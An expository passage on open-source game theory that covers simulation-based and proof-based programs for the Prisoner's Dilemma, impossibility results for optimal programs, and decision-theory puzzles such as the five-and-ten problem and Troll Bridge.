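The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and averages −ε, whereas DUPOC would get 0. Reducing ε makes this loss smaller but the chains longer. At ε = 0.1, the program loses an average of 0.1 to DefectBot and needs ten runs on average against its copy; at ε = 0.01, it loses 0.01 and needs a hundred.

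### A repeated game inside a single move

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous action. In a chain of simulations, the innermost run corresponds to the first round, since it acts without any earlier action to respond to. Each run above it responds to one earlier action by the opponent. The outermost run produces the real move, and chance determines how many simulated rounds come before it.

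The comparison also explains the loss to DefectBot. Tit for tat loses 1 to a constant defector in the first round and nothing after that. The real move has probability ε of being a first round, so the expected loss is ε.

Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way. The designer chooses an opening action and a rule, π, for responding to the opponent's last action. Oesterheld calls the resulting program an εGroundedπBot, and he proves that such programs inherit properties of their underlying strategies, including how exploitable they are.

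The construction covers only strategies that depend on one previous action of one opponent. It excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", in which a player repeats their own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, because the program would have to simulate itself as well as its opponent. It also excludes "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection and so depends on the whole history. Either strategy would require a program to start more than one simulation.

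### Why three players are harder than two

The obvious extension to three players is to run both opponents with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts $2(1-\epsilon)$ new ones on average, so at ε = 0.01, the tenth level down would contain an average of about 926 runs.

Cooper and colleagues show that such programs may never finish. Let $h$ be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it takes the default, or if it starts two simulations and both halt, so

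$$h=\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)h^2.$$

For ε below one half, the relevant solution is $h=\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. At ε = 0.01, the program halts about 1% of the time, barely more often than it takes its default. Raising ε to one half would make it halt, but it would then take its default half the time, whatever its opponents do.

In some games, a program needs to simulate only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. Copying a random opponent's action sustains full cooperation in this game when ε is at most one third. This works because defecting punishes everyone at once, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first.

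Other games require a program to punish the right player. In another example, players 2 and 3 can each give all three players 3 or keep 8, and player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's, which defects. Player 2's program may have defected unprovoked or to punish player 3 for defecting one level deeper in the simulation. A single simulation doesn't distinguish the two cases, and punishing the wrong player would reward the defector.

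### Making every simulation stop together

Cooper and colleagues keep simulations from running forever by changing how programs get their random numbers. Each program receives a long list of random numbers as part of its input and chooses the lists given to the programs it simulates.

Take ε = 0.1 and a list that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so the program is in round 4. To simulate round 3, it runs every program, including itself, on the list with the first number removed. It removes two numbers to simulate round 2 and three to simulate round 1. A program whose list starts with 0.04 is in round 1 and acts without simulating anything. All simulations of the same round receive the same list, so they all stop at the same depth and the tree stays finite.

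The tree still repeats the same simulations many times. Unless programs avoid this repetition, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But with $n$ players, each round contains only $n$ different simulations. If a program stores and reuses their results, the expected running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

A program can now see the full history, so it can play grim trigger and tell who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players when the players also share one public list of random numbers. For any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum the others can hold them to, these programs have an equilibrium that achieves those payoffs.

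With a public list, the programs can also coordinate their random choices. In the game of fighting and relinquishing, for example, they can take turns to fight, which programs that randomise independently can't do.

The new programs need a common source of random numbers, though they don't need identical texts as CliqueBot does. Each program must punish the others for using private random numbers, since a simulation can't reproduce a real choice that depends on them, and it must recognise when another program is only carrying out such a punishment. Filan objects that the real world has many public sources of randomness and no obvious one to agree on. Oesterheld accepts that the new programs require coordination that the original two-player program did not. The programs still halt if their designers choose different values of ε, but the match with a repeated game no longer holds.

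### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a public list, each program has to feed its private list to its simulations. It then simulates its own repeated game, which may go quite differently from the one its opponent simulates. A simulated defection doesn't show that the opponent will defect in the real game, so a player can gain by defecting only occasionally.

A game of trust shows how much this matters even with two players. Player 1 has \$3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to \$6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns \$4.

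| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability $q$, independently in each run, player 2 averages $(1-q)(2+4q)$. Being always fair gives 2, but being greedy a quarter of the time gives 2.25. If player 1's program does two independent runs and sends only if both are fair, player 2 averages

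$$(1-q)^2(2+4q)=2-6q^2+4q^3,$$

which is never more than 2. The second run removes the temptation.

Cooper and colleagues use two runs in this way to build an equilibrium in which player 1 sends and player 2 is fair. The equilibrium depends on player 2 submitting a constant program that runs nothing, so that running it twice doesn't start a growing tree of runs. They prove that ε-grounded programs with private lists can't reach this outcome. Looking at many simulated rounds doesn't help, because player 2's program can base its choice in every round on the same distant number in the list, making player 2 greedy in all of the rounds or in none.

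With three players, the punishers may also fail to act together. Three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. If pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, each of the others independently detects this with probability at most 3/4, so both hire the lawyer with probability at most 9/16. Even against the best available punishment, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. With a public list, the other two would detect the defection together, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

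Cooper and colleagues extend this negative result to every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it. They don't let such a program run its opponents against something like CliqueBot, since this would indirectly allow text comparison. Without shared randomness, no equilibrium of these programs makes all three pirates cooperate with certainty, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem does not hold for these programs. It is still unknown exactly which payoffs these programs can reach.

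The problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues show that a folk theorem still holds with private lists when each payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The payoffs used here have that form, so simulation can support every lopsided agreement that gives both players more than 0, including the tilted program's.

### Whether different designs cooperate

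A program robust to added comments may still fail against an opponent built on a different principle. Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility examines this by pairing the ε-grounded FairBot with three programs that search for proofs.

DUPOC's code implies that it cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. The FairBot's code implies that it cooperates if DUPOC does, because it either cooperates by default or copies DUPOC. A proof that the FairBot cooperates would therefore make the FairBot cooperate, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Oesterheld compares playing against the ε-grounded FairBot to playing against a copy of oneself.

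CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Here, that implication is the second step of the argument above, and CIMCIC can prove it directly from the FairBot's code, without Löb's theorem.

The original PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It would therefore defect against the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld changes the test so that the opponent must defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate as long as θ ≤ 1 − ε. If ε ≤ 2/3 as well, any two of the four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

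For simplicity, the note mostly ignores proof budgets, which matters little for DUPOC but more for PrudentBot. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a notice to their paper saying that bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved, and PrudentBot's case is still open.

The default action matters in these mixed matches too. If the ε-grounded FairBot defaulted to D, it would defect with probability at least ε against any opponent. DUPOC could then never prove that the FairBot was certain to cooperate, so DUPOC would defect and the FairBot would copy it. With C as the default, the FairBot cooperates even with CUPOD, which defects against its own copy. CUPOD can't prove that the FairBot is certain to defect, because the FairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so CUPOD cooperates and the FairBot copies it.

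### Proof and simulation compared

Filan finds the ε-grounded program wasteful because two of them pass the same answer back and forth more often as ε shrinks, while two DUPOCs need a proof whose length doesn't depend on how small a risk of exploitation they will accept. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler (the software that prepares a program to run) could recognise the pattern, draw the depth of the chain at random and return C without running any of the chain. The DUPOCs' advantage is also limited to the length of the proof, since they still have to find it, while the ε-grounded FairBot takes a few lines of ordinary code and needs no search. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes simulation as the more intuitive route, though it lists long running times as a weakness.

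Simulation has a clearer advantage when the opponent's code is hard to understand. The ε-grounded FairBot only has to run the code that DUPOC would have to analyse, and it treats any two programs the same if they act alike. Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks, which one can run but may be unable to prove anything about. But one run shows only a single action, while a proof can establish that an opponent will cooperate every time, or with at least a certain probability.

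With either approach, the designer still has to get the details right. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, a program that estimates its opponent's probability of cooperating and cooperates with a probability ε higher. Two NicerBots both cooperate with probability 1, the only probability that neither can exceed. But an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε also gets full cooperation from NicerBot, and earns $3-(1-\epsilon)=2+\epsilon$ instead of the 2 it would earn by always cooperating. NicerBot is therefore not a best response to itself. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem because it cooperates with probability $\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)p$, which reaches 1 only when the opponent's probability $p$ does.

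## Why no program is best against every opponent

CliqueBot, DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot each do well against some opponents and badly against others. A designer might hope to find a program that does at least as well as every alternative, whoever the opponent is. Barasz and colleagues show in two sentences that no such program exists. For any program X, let player 2 submit the following, where `X_TEXT` is a stored copy of X's text:

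```python
def SpurnX(opp):
    return D if opp == X_TEXT else C
```

SpurnX defects against X and cooperates with every other program, including a copy of X with one added comment. Against SpurnX, X therefore gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, while any other program gets 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating.

Swapping C and D in SpurnX gives an opponent that cooperates with X alone. Against this opponent, X gets at least 2 and every other program gets at most 0. So every program, even CooperateBot, is the only best response to some opponent. Game theorists often simplify a game by deleting dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. The program game has no dominated strategies to delete if designers may submit any text.

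### Three definitions of a fair opponent

One could object that SpurnX is unfair because it punishes X for its text, whatever X does, so losing to it isn't evidence that X is badly designed. To make this objection precise, we must say what a fair opponent may respond to. (Philosophers face a similar question when choosing problems to compare decision theories.) There are at least three possible answers, each letting the opponent respond to more than the one before.

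| A program's payoff may depend only on | Allows | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| the action it takes | DefectBot | the ε-grounded FairBot |
| how it behaves against this opponent | the ε-grounded FairBot | PrudentBot |
| how it behaves against all opponents | PrudentBot | CliqueBot |

The first two differ only for programs that randomise. Suppose one program always defects and another defects half the time, and both happen to defect in the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot may have cooperated with the second because a simulated run of that program returned C. The two programs would then get different payoffs for the same action, because they behave differently against this opponent.

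PrudentBot fails the second definition because it also checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot. CliqueBot fails even the third, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with an added comment.

Barasz and colleagues formalize the third definition. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if Peano Arithmetic proves, for each possible opponent, that they take the same action against it. A program is behavioural if Peano Arithmetic proves that it treats any two equivalent programs alike. They show that all *modal agents* are behavioural. A modal agent is a program whose actions depend only on what it can prove about how the opponent acts against it and against simpler modal agents. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all modal agents.

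These definitions also exclude some opponents that aren't malicious. DUPOC fails all three because it may cooperate with a simply written program and defect against a convoluted one that behaves identically, although nobody designed it to punish particular source code. A result that holds only for fair opponents may therefore not apply to a program with a limited proof budget.

### Two opponents that no program can satisfy

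Even the third definition doesn't rescue the idea of a best program. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. Here it can simply run its opponent, and we can pair it with a program that does the reverse:

```python
def TrollBot(opp):
    return opp(DefectBot)

def ReverseTrollBot(opp):
    return D if opp(DefectBot) == C else C
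```

The two programs can't get stuck in a loop, because each runs its opponent only against DefectBot, which doesn't run other programs. The table shows the payoffs a program can get.

| Program's action against DefectBot | Against TrollBot | Against ReverseTrollBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 or 3 | −1 or 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 or 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 |

One program can earn 3 against TrollBot and another can earn 3 against ReverseTrollBot, but no program can earn more than 0 against both. Both opponents respond only to a program's behaviour, so rewriting its code without changing what it does won't change its score.

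Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Neither of the two can therefore be better than the other against every modal opponent.

The second definition would exclude both trolls, because they respond to how a program treats someone else. But it would also exclude PrudentBot, which makes the same kind of check for a good reason, to find out whether it can safely defect.

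The second definition removes the conflict between opponents, at least for programs that don't randomise. A program's action against one opponent no longer affects its payoff against another, so a table listing the best action against each opponent would describe an ideal program. The table exists as a mathematical object, but it is infinitely long, so a program would have to compute its entries.

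### Opponents that take too long to understand

Barasz and colleagues use a family of programs called WaitFairBot to show that modal agents can't compute the whole table. Each WaitFairBot is a slow version of FairBot with a waiting time, K. In terms of the levels used earlier for FairBot, it defects at every level up to K, and after that it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. The second definition allows WaitFairBot because it responds only to how its opponent acts against it.

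CooperateBot earns 2 against WaitFairBot. FairBot earns 0, because WaitFairBot's defection at level 0 makes FairBot defect from level 1 onwards, and both end up defecting. A version of FairBot with a stronger proof system can keep cooperating for more levels, but according to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails when K is large enough. They only outline the proof, in a footnote.

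If they are right, no modal agent is best against all the opponents that the second definition allows. Cooperating with DefectBot gives a modal agent 1 less than defecting would. But if the agent defects against DefectBot, it will fail to cooperate with some WaitFairBot that would have cooperated with CooperateBot.

Restricting the opponents to modal agents can also hide a program's flaws. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with JustBot, which cooperates with any program it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. An opponent that cooperates only with a program whose source code exactly matches FairBot's can exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot always acts as FairBot does and modal agents treat the two alike. A test that uses only modal opponents would therefore give JustBot the same score as FairBot.

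Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a weaker definition of optimality would be both natural and useful, and note that slightly more expressive programs might avoid some of these obstacles. They also suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, since programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This is plausible, but it is a guess about which opponents exist, and they say they don't know how to formalize it.

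### Predicting the opponent's action

Writing a program that predicts its opponent's move and chooses the best reply doesn't solve these problems, because two such programs can't always both succeed. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. If both programs predicted correctly, player 1's would show the same side as player 2's, and player 2's would show the opposite side from player 1's. These can't both happen, so at least one program must predict wrongly or never finish. If each program predicts by running the other, they loop forever, as two CopyBots do.

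Extra computing power can help a program predict a weaker opponent, but not an equally powerful one. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) argues that players with identical computing power may fail to reach any stable equilibrium in some games. It also argues that letting players pretend to be weaker than they are removes every Nash equilibrium in Matching Pennies.

For any program that player 1 submits, player 2 can write one that beats it:

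```python
def Contrary(opp):
    return tails if opp(Contrary) == heads else heads
```

Contrary runs player 1's program and shows the opposite side to the one that program chooses, so any player 1 program that always halts loses to Contrary. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite decimal. Cantor constructs a number that differs from each decimal on the list in at least one digit, just as Contrary's choice differs from the choice of each such program.

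This argument shows that no program can always choose the best reply to its opponent's *action*. A program can fail to do that and still earn as much as any other program would against the same opponent. Contrary beats every program that halts, so they all earn −1 against it, and the argument doesn't show that player 1 should have submitted a different one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always chooses the best reply to its opponent's action may not earn the most possible against that opponent. DefectBot always chooses the best reply, but it earns 0 against CliqueBot, while a copy of CliqueBot would earn 2.

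### Players as Turing machines

Economists reached results of this kind before anyone wrote about FairBot. They modelled players as Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer with a finite list of instructions and unlimited memory. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) began by noting that game theory had, by his count, at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium with a serious claim to be the right one. The second part, Binmore (1988), explored what modelling rational players as computing machines would require.

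Binmore thought that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play, and not only do well against players who reason as it does. He compared a player without this ability to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. His machines could read each other's code before playing, and each tried to simulate the other's reasoning. He took the resulting regress to show that perfect rationality is unattainable. (He also thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

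In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The result holds even when all the machines are optimisers, so it doesn't depend on perverse opponents like Contrary. Anderlini attributes it to the fact that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational.

In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) found a more positive result by restricting both the games and the opponents. If the players use rational algorithms and the game belongs to a class he calls solvable, they can act rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Players can also act rationally in many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational for all of them.

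These impossibility results depend on what happens when a program never halts. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action for this case. His example is a game called the Battle of the Sexes:

| | Player 2 picks a | Player 2 picks b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each player does best by matching the other. Suppose either player plays b by default if their program never halts, and player 1 submits a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its output. If the opponent's program halts, player 1 matches its action. If it never halts, player 1's program doesn't either, so both players play b and still match. Player 1's program therefore always gives player 1 a best reply, even against another program of the same kind.

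More generally, Rubinstein shows that both players have such programs whenever their default actions form a Nash equilibrium. If player 1's default is a and player 2's is b, player 1 has no such program, because player 2 can submit a program that runs player 1's and does the opposite. If neither program halts, the players take their default actions, which also differ.

In Matching Pennies, no pair of defaults is a Nash equilibrium, but the construction still works for one of the players. If both defaults are heads, player 1 can run player 2's program and copy its move. If player 2's program also tries to predict its opponent, the two programs simulate each other forever, so both show heads by default and player 1 wins. Player 2 therefore has no program that wins against every opponent, because it would have to beat player 1's copying program. As with the ε-grounded FairBot, the result depends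 on a seemingly minor detail about what happens at the end of a chain of simulations.

Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much about the limits of rationality from these impossibility results. He thinks the more interesting difficulties come from ordinary limits on time, size and the ability to calculate.

*Undecidable Statements in Game Theory* (Ewerhart, 1997) traces several impossibility results to statements about the game that players can neither prove nor disprove from their assumptions. Ewerhart argues that the problem disappears if each player has a private model of the others. A player can then choose the best reply to the model's prediction, although it may be wrong.

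### What a designer can still aim for

If no program randomises, a single known program in the Prisoner's Dilemma always has a best response, because the only possible payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and one of these must be the highest that any program earns against it. Finding a program that earns that payoff may be very hard. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that include a valid proof of some unsolved conjecture in a comment. A designer who can't find a proof won't know whether any program does better than DefectBot against this opponent.

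In repeated games, even the best response to a known program can be impossible to compute. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves this for a large class of games in which later rounds count for less, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best response.

A designer who doesn't know the opponent can estimate how common each type is and maximise the average payoff. Suppose a fraction $t$ of opponents are TrollBots, $r$ are ReverseTrollBots and $d$ are DefectBots. A program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against the other two averages $3t-d$, while one that always defects averages $3r$. Cooperating with DefectBot is therefore better when

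$$t>r+\frac{d}{3}.$$

If there are no ReverseTrollBots, it is better to cooperate with DefectBot once there is more than one TrollBot for every three DefectBots. If the two kinds of troll are equally common, their effects cancel out and it is better to defect. So the suggestion that a designer can ignore trolls holds as long as there are few of them or the two kinds are about equally common.

A designer who can't estimate these fractions can look for guarantees instead. An unexploitable program never earns less than 0 against any opponent, and the impossibility results don't change this. SpurnX can deny such a program the benefits of cooperation but can't make it cooperate with a defector. But DefectBot offers the same guarantee, so a useful program must also be guaranteed to reach mutual cooperation with a stated class of opponents.

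Critch's theorem about G-fair agents gives DUPOC a guarantee of this kind when budgets are suitable, but DUPOC isn't a best response to every G-fair agent. CooperateBot is G-fair, and DUPOC earns 2 against it, while DefectBot would earn 3.

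## How a program goes wrong in evaluating its own actions

A program that compares its own actions needs counterfactuals, because it will take only one of those actions. CliqueBot and DUPOC don't need them because they only check facts about the opponent. Other programs evaluate what would happen if they took a given action, and the obvious way to do this is to search for a proof of a statement such as "if I defect, I get 3".

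### When "if" is true for the wrong reason

In formal arithmetic, "if A, then B" is a material conditional, which means only that A is false or B is true. It is therefore true whenever A is false, whatever B is. DefectBot never cooperates, so "if DefectBot cooperates, its owner gets a million" and "if DefectBot cooperates, its owner loses a million" are both true. Neither would help anyone decide whether to cooperate. A useful counterfactual must be able to be false even when its "if" part never happens.

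Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities, $P(s\mid a)=P(s\wedge a)/P(a)$, which have a similar problem. If a program is certain it won't take an action, it gives that action a probability of zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as one of several problems for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### The five-and-ten problem

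Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a worse problem with a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. There is no opponent and no uncertainty, and the agent cares only about money. In the notation used here for proof searches, their agent and its world look like this:

```python
def Agent():
    for x, y in [(5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5)]:
        if proof_search(k, f"(Agent() == 5 => World() == {x}) and "
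                           f"(Agent() == 10 => World() == {y})"):
            return 5
    return 10

def World():
    return Agent()
```

`World` lets `Agent` choose between \$5 and \$10 and pays it the amount it chooses. `Agent` searches for a proof that taking the \$5 pays more than taking the \$10, and takes the \$5 only if it finds one. If the search is long enough, `Agent` always takes the \$5, even though such a proof seems impossible.

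Let $P$ be the statement "if Agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0".

1. Suppose the search can find a proof of $P$. Then `Agent` takes the \$5.
2. `World` pays \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. `Agent` doesn't take the \$10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, it is true. This follows from the code, so the system can prove it.
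5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable, so `Agent` finds a proof and takes the \$5.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same result for a search with a limit, as long as the limit is high enough.

Every statement in this proof is true. The system can also prove the sensible statement "if Agent takes the \$10, it gets \$10", and the two statements don't contradict each other. Together they imply that `Agent` won't take the \$10. *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines the phenomenon as an unduly low evaluation of an action, where the evaluation is provable only because it is self-fulfilling. A longer search doesn't help, because it will still find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the \$10 and so never sees what it would have received.

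Demski and Garrabrant accept the objection that the code is rigged, since a proof can only ever lead `Agent` to take the \$5. They instead consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions pay and then takes the better one. If this agent tries short proofs first, it will take the \$10, because the sensible proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If a designer replaced `World` with a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof might be a spurious one that uses Löb's theorem to bypass the convolutions. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, one participant likewise expects the agent to find the right proof first in simple cases, but sees a growing risk of spurious proofs as the world gets more complicated.

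Demski and Garrabrant think that it often doesn't help for an agent to be uncertain of what it will do, as any real agent is because its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty also makes conditional probabilities well defined, but it doesn't make them sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might then expect turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too. The agent is making a mistake if that is its only reason for turning left.

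People seem to manage without a theory of how to evaluate actions they won't take. Someone who knows they will take the \$10 may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still take the \$10. The formal agent reaches equally absurd conclusions about taking the \$10, and so doesn't take it.

### The chicken rule

The usual repair is to make the agent take any action that it proves it won't take. This is known as the chicken rule, and it goes at the start of the agent's code:

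```python
for action in [5, 10]:
    if proof_search(K, f"Agent() != {action}"):
        return action
```

The budget $K$ is somewhat larger than $k$. Suppose the system had a proof of $P$ within the original budget. With a few more lines, it could combine $P$ with "if Agent takes the \$10, it gets \$10" to prove that `Agent` doesn't take the \$10. The chicken rule would then make `Agent` take the \$10, unless it had already taken the \$5 after proving that it wouldn't. Either way the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. So $P$ has no proof within the budget. The same goes for the other two statements that `Agent` tries to prove, so it takes the \$10 by default.

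The Löbian argument fails at its first step. "The search can find a proof of $P$" no longer implies that `Agent` takes the \$5, because the chicken rule might act first. To rule that out, the system would have to prove that it never proves a false statement about `Agent`, which it generally can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The rule adds an instruction that a sound system never carries out. The system can't prove this, which is enough to cause problems elsewhere.

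### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent chooses between crossing a bridge and wading through a stream. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for wading, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge, which it will do if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so they would expect any crossing to be safe.

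The agent uses the chicken rule. If the rule doesn't apply, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if there is a tie. Let $X$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that $X$ is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. It must have crossed either because it proved that it wouldn't cross or because it proved that crossing pays 10.
3. In the second case, the proof that crossing pays 10 and the proof of $X$ together show that the agent doesn't cross. So in both cases, Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
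4. The agent does cross, however, and Peano Arithmetic can reproduce the computation that led it to do so. It therefore proves a contradiction.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

If $X$ is provable, crossing leads to −10, so $X$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $X$ is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and wades.

The decision to wade is defensible, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's own logic is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that. But the agent is *certain* that the bridge would have blown up, which is odd. It reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, when crossing a bridge can't affect arithmetic.

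In a probabilistic version, this odd belief leads the agent to make a harmful mistake. The agent gives probability 0 to anything it can disprove. The chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It then expects less from crossing than from wading, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. As before, Löb's theorem gives the agent a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so it wades.

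The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross as long as the chance of a safe crossing was more than about one in ten million. This agent still refuses, because it has proved that the explosion would happen. A troll that also punishes crossing on a tie can make an agent refuse even if it breaks ties in favour of crossing rather than wading.

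The Troll Bridge agent's reasoning is circular. It judges crossing to be foolish because it leads to an explosion, and it expects an explosion because crossing would be foolish. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to infer that something had gone wrong with its logic, but the agent is still deciding whether to cross. Similarly, suppose a chess player sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player would be wrong to reject the sacrifice by reasoning, "Only weak players give up their queen, and a weak player would bungle the checkmate, so if I give up my queen I will bungle it." The player has to work out where the move leads before concluding that it is weak.

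The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs, but an agent that follows it fails at Troll Bridge. The rule is still worth having, because spurious proofs can arise in a choice as simple as the one between \$5 and \$10, while the Troll Bridge failure requires an environment that someone has built around the agent's own reasoning. Making the agent follow logic less strictly can also block the proof, but then making its reasoning more accurate would make its decisions worse.

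### CIMCIC

These conditionals also appear in programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues call one of them CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation" from the opponent:

```python
def CIMCIC_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "(CIMCIC_k(opp) == C) => (opp(CIMCIC_k) == C)"):
        return C
    return D
```

DUPOC has to prove that the opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC has to prove only that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. This conditional statement is closer to what a player deciding whether to cooperate wants to know.

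Critch and colleagues prove that two CIMCICs cooperate when their budgets are large. A standoff might seem likely, since each cooperates if the other will and nothing in the code makes either go first. For exact copies, the proof takes hardly any logic, because both halves of the conditional are the same statement, "CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC". Each program only needs to prove something of the form "if $p$, then $p$".

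The argument relies more on Löb's theorem if two designers write the rule in different ways. Suppose there is a proof, of at most $k/2$ characters, that both programs cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of either program's conditional, and for large $k$ the longer proof still fits into $k$ characters. Both programs then find their proofs and cooperate. A short enough proof of mutual cooperation would therefore make its own conclusion true, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues use the same argument, including the $k/2$ limit, to show that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate.

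DefectBot seems to pose a danger to CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if CIMCIC cooperates, DefectBot cooperates". DefectBot never cooperates, so the conditional is true only if CIMCIC defects. CIMCIC does defect, so the conditional is vacuously true. If CIMCIC could prove the conditional, it would cooperate and get −1.

CIMCIC can't prove that if it cooperates, DefectBot will too. If it found a proof, it would cooperate while DefectBot defected, making the conditional false. So the search fails, as AntiBot's does, and both programs get 0.

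The protection holds against every opponent, as Duclaux and colleagues explain in their version of the proof. Whenever CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved its conditional, so the conditional is true. The "if" part is also true because CIMCIC is cooperating, so the opponent cooperates too.

### DIMCID

Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", to pre-empt exploitation:

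```python
def DIMCID_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "(DIMCID_k(opp) == C) => (opp(DIMCID_k) == D)"):
        return D
    return C
```

In 2022, Critch and colleagues set DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it "easy", and gave (C,C) as the answer. CooperateBot never defects, so it seems that DIMCID could never prove that its own cooperation leads to defection, and should therefore cooperate by default.

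Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that the answer is wrong. Take any opponent, and let $p$ be the statement "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and $q$ the statement "this opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not $p$, then $q$". As a material conditional, this means the same as "$p$ or $q$", so DIMCID's code gives

$$p \leftrightarrow \Box_k(p\vee q).$$

The rest takes three steps.

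1. Suppose $p$ has a proof. One more line turns it into a proof of $p\vee q$, because a true statement remains true when "or $q$" follows it.
2. DIMCID finds the proof of $p\vee q$ and defects. So $\Box p\to p$.
3. By Löb's theorem, $p$ is provable. DIMCID defects.

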